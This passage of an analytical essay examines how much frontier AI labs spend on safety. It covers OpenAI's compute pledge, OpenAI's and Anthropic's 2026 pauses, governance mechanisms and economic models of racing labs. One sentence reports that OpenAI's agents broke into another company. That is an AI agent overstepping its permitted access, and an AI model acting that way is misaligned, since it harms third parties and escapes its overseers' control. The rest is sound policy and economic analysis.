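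Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes Altman in 2024 describing the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". The original 2023 pledge applied only to compute that OpenAI had already secured, and that whole share was for one kind of research. The 2024 wording could refer to current compute, and OpenAI can count any safety work under it, including the routine protection of its products.

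Suppose Lab A had made the same pledge when it owned 10,000 chips. The pledge would commit it to 2,000 chips, or 2 percent of the 100,000 it has now. The later wording might commit it to 20,000, but it could count work that the original team never did. Leike and Altman could both have been right about whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because they may have been measuring different things. Neither news report includes a figure that would settle whether it did. Windows Central also summarized "at least 20%" as "up to 20%".

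Both companies gave something up in 2026, which is better evidence than a promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

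In September OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has held that model back and paused internal training. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It says its new requirements slow its releases.

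Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent to compute. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI pledged in 2023. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it is added to the compute that runs the monitored models, and is not a share of all OpenAI's chips. If Lab A had 100,000 chips and ran the monitored models on 10,000 of them, the monitoring would take another 2,000, or 2 percent of its total compute.

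OpenAI has also reportedly shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety work. If that means 5 to 10 percent of all its compute, Lab A would have to move 5,000 to 10,000 chips to do the same, which would double or triple its safety compute.

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was postponing the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so the transfers would roughly double that number, although Anthropic considers the count too low.

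UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, but continued research on a smaller scale.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The wait doesn't apply to safety work. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If each counted as a new frontier model, the rule would keep the newest model out of capability research about a third of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the rule would slow them down by much less than a third.

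These steps were costly, but a lab that cared only about profit might have taken some of them too. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its leaders' motives, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay was partly meant to protect the new model from theft, and a lab would spend something on that even if the model were harmless.

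The delay also did not affect Anthropic's sources of revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks before the announcement. The post also cites Amodei's October account of a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders will give up months of commercial advantage for safety, though nobody knows whether they would give up years.

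### What the lab can afford

Anthropic can now afford a much larger safety budget than it could a year ago. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. That is more than the $69 billion the planner would have Lab B spend. But Anthropic's compute alone was costing close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, so it could not put all the proceeds into safety without raising more money for everything else.

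A lead over rivals is harder to replace than money. Mathur reports that Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks. If METR is right about how fast AI is improving, Anthropic's six-week delay gives up as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks would have before October 2025.

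In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

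Whether the clause makes sense depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help. Accidents are different, because a second careless lab adds a second chance of disaster. Suppose a rival's system has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident, and Lab A's has a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 6 percent. If Lab A lowers its standards to the rival's level, that chance rises to almost 10 percent.

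Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This leaves the lab free to continue when the race is closest, which is also when it will be most tempted to cut corners.

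Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, even though Amodei was describing a race whose leaders were only months apart. OpenAI had left its 20 percent pledge officially in place while its former head of alignment said the company was not meeting it. Nobody could have predicted either company's actions from its promises.

### Whether rivals copy

Amodei's answer to competitive pressure is a "race to the top". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* contrasted it with a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff.

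Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says that once a few recruits have cited a practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. His account is first-hand, but he has an interest in the conclusion and doesn't name the practices or the companies.

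Competition for researchers can raise the minimum safety standard across labs, but only through practices that researchers notice and value at more than they cost. Suppose Lab A adopts a safety practice for $5 million a year, and it attracts ten researchers whom Lab A would otherwise have had to pay an extra $1 million each. The practice saves Lab A a net $5 million, so rivals have good reason to copy it. Once they all have it, no researcher will choose Lab A because of it, though a lab that dropped it might lose staff.

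A long delay is much harder to copy than a published technique. A rival can save money by using the technique, but if it copies the delay, it gives up weeks in which it could have gained on the lab that stopped. When OpenAI reported its pause in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to follow, according to Constantin. Anthropic's own delay came three months later. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's faster pace.

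InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Labs also can't copy each other's safeguards if they don't know what those are. OpenAI now wants common standards so that labs that take more precautions don't fall behind.

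The race to the top on safety can also speed up AI development. Amodei concedes that a lab has more influence on others when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into both the safety race and the race to build more capable AI. He thinks this is a bad trade if the level of safety at the top is still far too low. He also worries that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices mainly to show that they would fit in.

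Even if American labs copied one another perfectly, that might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His argument depends on how hard alignment is. If another year or two of work were enough, copying among American labs might give them most of the time they need.

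According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

### What could make a promise binding

A promise binds a lab only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose Lab A has promised to delay a training run for six weeks, and the delay would cost it $120 million. If breaking the promise would cost $40 million in lost customers and staff, a lab that cares only about money will break it. If Lab A had also signed a contract to pay $100 million to a charity for breaking the promise, the total cost would be $140 million, and it would keep its word. Economists call this a commitment device. A lab can try to build one into its ownership and management, or make its conduct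 more visible so that breaking a promise does more damage to its reputation.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. If Lab B took this form, its directors could spend $46 billion on safety instead of $23 billion with less fear that shareholders would sue, but the form would not require them to. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares, so they could not sue to enforce it.

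A company can also give some of its power to people who don't profit from it. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

A safety committee on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt an OpenAI release, under terms that Delaware's attorney general set out when the company restructured in 2025. OpenAI says this committee "may" oversee its decisions about whether a model is safe enough to advance, which leaves open how often it does.

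OpenAI's history shows that a board with full legal control of a lab can still be unable to enforce a decision its staff oppose. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. Trustees who ordered a lab to triple its safety budget might face the same threat if the staff disagreed. They would be in a much stronger position if the staff wanted the money spent.

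Published figures would make promises easier to check. The 20 percent pledge did not specify a number of chips, a yearly schedule or who would verify it. Lab A could instead publish a definition of safety work, promise to use at least 8,000 chips for it in every month of 2027, and pay an auditor to check the logs. Outsiders would then know within weeks whether the lab had kept its promise.

Anthropic's delay falls well short of this standard. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. Its 14-day rule exempts safety work, but the company decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability research. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

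Outside evaluators could check such claims. For an earlier study, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though the labs let it use their models for free. This makes METR less dependent on the labs than a paid auditor would be, but it still needs their permission to do the work.

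Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. An evaluator can still expose a lab that misleads the public about its overall position. But METR could not make Anthropic spend more on safety, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

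### What a stock-market listing changes

Going public makes some of a lab's statements more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for false claims in its prospectus. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches thinks this is the delay Amodei announced on 30 November, and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something, although outsiders can't check the dates.

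This liability also gives a lab a reason to promise less. If Anthropic told investors that it would spend 20 percent of its compute on safety and then spent 10 percent, the investors could sue. Anthropic can end an experiment without that risk. Its draft prospectus left out how much it had spent on safety research, so investors have no baseline for spotting a cut.

The new shareholders may also care less about safety than the old ones did. Early investors could study Anthropic's unusual aims before they bought a stake. Index funds buy the shares because the company is in an index, whatever it spends on safety. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. That warning gives its directors some protection if they later accept such losses, but shareholders can still press them not to.

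There is little evidence so far of how investors will react. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global share indexes. If the delay was the one in the prospectus, investors had also known about it for a month. The price rise therefore can't show whether they saw the delay as a cost.

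Listing also changes who can sue the directors. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the balance between profit and public benefit only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that stake would have been worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, and several shareholders can combine their holdings. Many more shareholders can now sue Anthropic's directors, whether they think the company neglects its public mission or spends too much on safety.

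## What rivalry between labs does to the budget

Lab B chose its $23 billion as though no other lab existed. Real labs have rivals close behind them, and a lab that spends time or money on safety may lose the market to one that doesn't. Researchers have built several models of this pressure. Most predict that more rivals mean more risk, but their results differ on whether labs can stop racing on their own.

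### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because no other team finishes its AI.

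Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since the AI has to work before it matters who built it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

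s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling either the number of teams or the cost of losing therefore halves the level of safety, unless teams were already at the maximum.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping all safety, they give these chances of disaster:

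| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to cut safety just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

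Adding teams to a race can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. With μ = 10 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 0.75 percent with two teams to 0.04 percent with five.

The model assumes that all safety work slows a lab down. Askell and colleagues point out that a race to the bottom can happen even if safety work speeds a lab up somewhat, as long as the same money would have bought more speed elsewhere. They think competing labs could keep cutting safety spending until even winning was barely worthwhile.

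### What a prize does to Lab B's budget

Suppose that leading the market is worth $400 billion, and that every $1 billion Lab B spends on safety lowers its chance of leading by one percentage point. Each $1 billion of safety spending then also reduces the lab's expected gain by $4 billion, for a total cost of $5 billion.

Each billion still removes about a tenth of the remaining expected harm, but Lab B now stops when that tenth is worth $5 billion. That leaves $50 billion of expected harm, or 5 percent of its owners' $1 trillion:

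s = 10 × ln(10% ÷ 5%) = 10 × ln(2) ≈ 7

Lab B's safety budget falls from about $23 billion to about $7 billion, and the remaining risk rises from 1 to 5 percent. If each billion spent on safety lowered Lab B's expected prize by $9 billion, Lab B would spend nothing. The planner would still spend $69 billion, because the prize Lab B loses goes to another lab and the world as a whole is no poorer.

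Rivalry also lowers safety spending by leaders who care about the public. If they count a tenth of the world's loss, they would spend $46 billion without a prize at stake and $30 billion with one. On this curve, rivalry cuts the budget by $16 billion whether the leaders are selfish or generous, which is 70 percent of the selfish leaders' budget but only 35 percent of the generous leaders' budget.

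Suppose Lab B has an identical rival, Lab C, and a catastrophe at either lab would ruin both. If both cut their budgets to $7 billion, neither gains ground on the other, and both end up worse off. Each saves $16 billion, but the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 2 percent to almost 10 percent, which adds about $78 billion to the expected losses of each lab's owners.

If the two labs could agree on a common budget, each would spend about $30 billion. Deciding alone, with no prize at stake, each would spend only $23 billion, because it would ignore the losses its safety work prevents at the other lab.

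### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much time competing labs would give up for safety. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, a stretch Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its compute for safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

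Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower lab understands more when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also means more months of running a dangerous model. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophes occur if none has occurred yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

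Let V be the cumulative hazard that disappears if every lab takes one more month. If only one of N labs takes the month, the total falls by just V/N, because only that lab's models become safer. The lab pays for this in two ways. It waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it r, and its odds of winning the prize get worse, which costs it κ(N−1)π/N. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

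V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for a payoff | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

A κ of 0.075 means that a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equally matched rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

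With these values, a racing lab waits another month only if V is at least 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, every lab waits together, so the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds of winning the race change. Waiting is then worthwhile for them if V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. If V is 5 percent, all three labs would gain by waiting together, but none would wait alone.

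The difference has a large effect on how fast the labs go:

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

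If Lab A followed the unlimited common rule, it would do capability research on 60 of its 100,000 chips. The cut is this deep because Gan assumes the labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do. Halving the research share therefore delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months. Over 69 months, compute would grow almost 3,000-fold, and customers would have to pay for most of that growth while the models they used barely improved. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

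Labs race because there is a prize for speed and because each lab ignores the harm it does to the others. Removing either problem makes catastrophe much less likely. Without the prize, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent. If the prize stays but each lab counts the full hazard its own research adds, it falls to 33 percent. The two problems reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much hazard to win the same prize.

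### More labs, and one lab that slows down

Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that additional rivals usually make the race worse. If the prize and the value of each lab stay the same, a lab with one rival accepts another month of delay when V is at least 5 percent. With two rivals, V must be at least 8.3 percent, and with three, at least 10.6 percent. Two labs would finish in about 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would put every chip not reserved for safety into capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance.

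These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows. But in the cases Gan calculated, which went up to five labs, the total risk still rose with every lab added.

To test unilateral commitments, Gan holds one lab at a low research share and lets the other two respond.

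| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe with one lab restrained | Chance if the same limit binds all three | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals did not slow down at all, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 61 percent, and their slowing lowers it by only another 4 points. They slow down because, with one competitor almost out of the race, each rival wins about half the time and so has more to lose and less to gain from speed.

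Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which is true in the model. But an 18-point drop in the chance of catastrophe would still benefit the world enormously. To achieve it, the lab would have to give up nearly all its capability research and almost certainly the prize. Anthropic's six-week delay is tiny by comparison, so it would reduce the risk far less.

A promise by all three labs to follow the common pace would not hold without enforcement either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan finds that the race would end without a rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added to the shared frontier. But labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

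### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research. Gan then chose κ, the strength of the contest, so that three labs would choose that share. The model can therefore show how strong rivalry would have to be to explain a race this fast, and how much a common rule would slow the labs, but not that rivalry actually makes labs race this fast.

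The results depend heavily on the 75 percent figure. Gan also tries 25 percent, which lowers the threshold for accepting a month of delay from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. A common rule then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 percent, the calibration breaks down, because labs would use more than half their compute for research even if speed won them nothing.

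The survey medians Jones cites, 5 and 10 percent, fall in that range. Gan's figure is for a full-speed race through the takeoff period, so it should be higher than an estimate made without assuming one, but nobody knows how much higher.

Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so the model shows how rivalry affects the time labs give to safety but not how it affects their staff or chips. When Gan imposes a larger safety share, the labs offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research.

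Customers also bring in no revenue in the model, so a lab that could choose its own safety share would move all its customer compute into safety. A real lab would lose its income by doing this, so Gan leaves out one of the main reasons to keep a safety budget small. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. A planner who counted those losses might slow the labs down even more.

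### When rivals stop racing

The labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. Real labs can watch each other and adjust their pace, and self-interest may then be enough to stop a race.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. All the danger comes from developing new technology, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of catastrophe outweighs the proportional gain in profit from continuing. For example, if another month would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the firm can safely stop, because its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone.

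This restraint can fail if a firm would learn much too late that its rival had stopped, and both may then keep racing until a catastrophe happens. It also fails when each firm thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop, because every equilibrium then ends in catastrophe.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, both firms face a hazard that may grow as the technology gets further ahead.

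The firms' choices depend on how that hazard compares with the profits from racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The example below uses α = 40 percent and β = 30 percent a year, and a safety speed of half the top speed. The hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety.

| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
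|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not an all-out race |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they slowed down together, but they can be stuck in a race. A firm that slows down alone gives up its lead for only a short period of safety, because its rival keeps going. An agreement could be particularly useful here, since neither firm would want to break it as long as it could see the other keeping to it.

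Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. If safety advanced at three quarters of the top speed instead of half, the limits in the example would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2.5 and 10 percent. Two firms that could previously only race at a hazard of 4 percent would then be able to pace.

Gan finds nearly the opposite. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 66 percent, but it would have fallen to 63 percent if labs had kept their old speed. The models differ because Gan's labs cannot respond to each other's restraint. Better safety research makes each month of waiting less valuable to them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to advance faster together without danger.

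The models also differ on transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. But each team in their model chooses only once, so it can use what it knows to decide how much risk to take, but not to reward a rival for holding back. Labs make such choices repeatedly, which is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh assume.

Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to pacing. If firms can see each other's progress only when a model is released, one can race in secret and keep the lead it builds before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that at moderate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if this delay in noticing is short enough. They suggest that a third-party evaluator working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten it.

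The conditions for restraint are only partly in place. OpenAI paused in August without knowing its rivals' standards, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. The models of pacing also include only two firms, while in reality several American labs are at the frontier, with Chinese labs behind them. But Fudenberg and Koh may be too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that firms care only about profit. They note that firms that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to pace.

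Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that danger alone may not stop firms from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off.

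Suppose a new system would earn Lab B $50 billion but has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe that would cost its owners $1 trillion. The expected gain is $45 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion, so Lab B would not build the system if it were alone. But if a rival is certain to build it anyway, Lab B's owners face the $100 billion expected loss even if Lab B stays out. Joining the race with an even chance of winning cuts their net expected loss to $77.5 billion.

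According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

In the same model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. The effect is less certain in Gan's model, where rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with the labs' other value. At Gan's baseline values, they don't respond to a small change at all. A lab that hopes to lead by example therefore can't assume its rivals will follow.

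In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, but they make it less safe when there are many. Limiting each lab's compute could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how many labs are competing.

### Whether safety research can help reckless labs

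Some advocates of regulation argue that without it, more safety research could make rivalry more dangerous and raise the overall risk. Careful labs would slow down as they adopted new precautions, letting reckless labs that ignored them pull ahead. That lead would keep growing because better AI speeds up research and attracts investors, and the reckless labs are the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

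In theory, safety work that delays a careful lab can raise the overall risk. Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab are equally likely to build a dangerous system first, and that only the first system matters. The careful lab's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the reckless lab's has a 5 percent chance, so the overall risk is 3 percent. New research then gives the careful lab tests that halve its risk to 0.5 percent but delay its system. If the delay lowers the lab's chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to 3.2 percent.

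A short delay would not make the tests do more harm than good. For that to happen, the careful lab's chance of being first has to fall below about 44 percent. This would take a delay of about three months if a head start changed those odds at the rate Gan assumes for the commercial prize. With a six-week delay, the tests would still lower the overall risk, to about 2.9 percent. The longest delay that is still worth accepting would be shorter if the leader's AI sped up its research, because a small lead would then grow quickly.

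The argument also depends on only the first system being dangerous. If either lab could cause a catastrophe, the initial risk would be about 6 percent, and the tests would lower it to about 5.5 percent even if the careful lab finished last. Gan assumes that either lab could, which is why one lab's restraint reduces the total risk in that model even though the lab gives up the lead.

The reckless lab may also become more careful once it is ahead. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows, if capabilities are public. The greater danger may come from the lab that has fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. If labs behave like this, a careful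 lab that falls behind may not stay careful. But players in a simplified game don't have a lab's staff, customers or legal duties, so this is weak evidence about what a company would do.

Investors don't always shun the more careful lab either: they bought Anthropic's shares despite its warning about the cost of safety measures.

How safety research affects the race depends mostly on what it produces. If a new test takes three months, careful labs may be the only ones to adopt it, and they may lose the lead as a result. A method that shortens an existing test from ten days to one helps careful labs catch up, and reckless labs are more likely to use it because it delays them less. This second kind of research reduces the alignment tax, so it can lower the risk even if no rule forces every lab to adopt it.

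## When customers and investors set the budget

A lab can recover some of its safety spending from its customers. If buyers pay less for a system that fails them, a lab that underspends on safety loses sales, so it should keep adding safety work until the last dollar spent brings in only one dollar of extra revenue. If buyers also bear all the harm, they will pay up to a dollar for every dollar of harm the lab prevents. The most profitable budget is then also the right one for society, and no regulator has to set it.

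Suppose 50 companies use Lab A's chatbot, and its mistakes cost each of them $300,000 a year. Extra training would cost Lab A $6 million a year and reduce each company's losses to $100,000. The companies would each pay up to $200,000 more a year for the better chatbot, or $10 million in total. Lab A would therefore pay for safety work like this even if its leaders cared only about profit.

The argument requires that buyers bear the harm themselves, since otherwise they have no reason to pay to prevent it. They also have to be able to see the defect, or they can't tell which lab deserves the higher price. Finally, they have to be able to switch labs, or a careless lab loses nothing.

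If buyers can watch what a system does to earlier customers, they don't have to inspect it themselves, as Askell and colleagues note. But this gives the lab a reason to make its system safer only if the lab knows how safe the system is and expects to deal with customers long enough for a bad reputation to hurt it. A lab that thinks the race will be over in two years has less reason to protect its reputation.

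### Clients that compete on safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that licenses a language model to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lose reputation when this happens, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

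The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each client then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. A client's cost per sale is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on, and k is the amount the client adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data help a travel agency less than the agency's own records do. Of the accident costs, b is the part that more training could prevent, β sets how fast that part falls, and a is the remaining cost. If β is 1, doubling the safety data halves the preventable cost.

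Each client adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. This gives a target for the total, k + n^ρ:

target = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each example costs λ, and A measures how much profit a client loses when its cost per sale rises. If β is 1 and accidents become four times as costly, clients aim for twice as much data. Clients add less data when the provider adds more, so the total stays at the target unless the provider's data alone exceeds it.

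Competition leads clients to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. A client with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. With five clients and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give these results, as long as the clients still add some data of their own:

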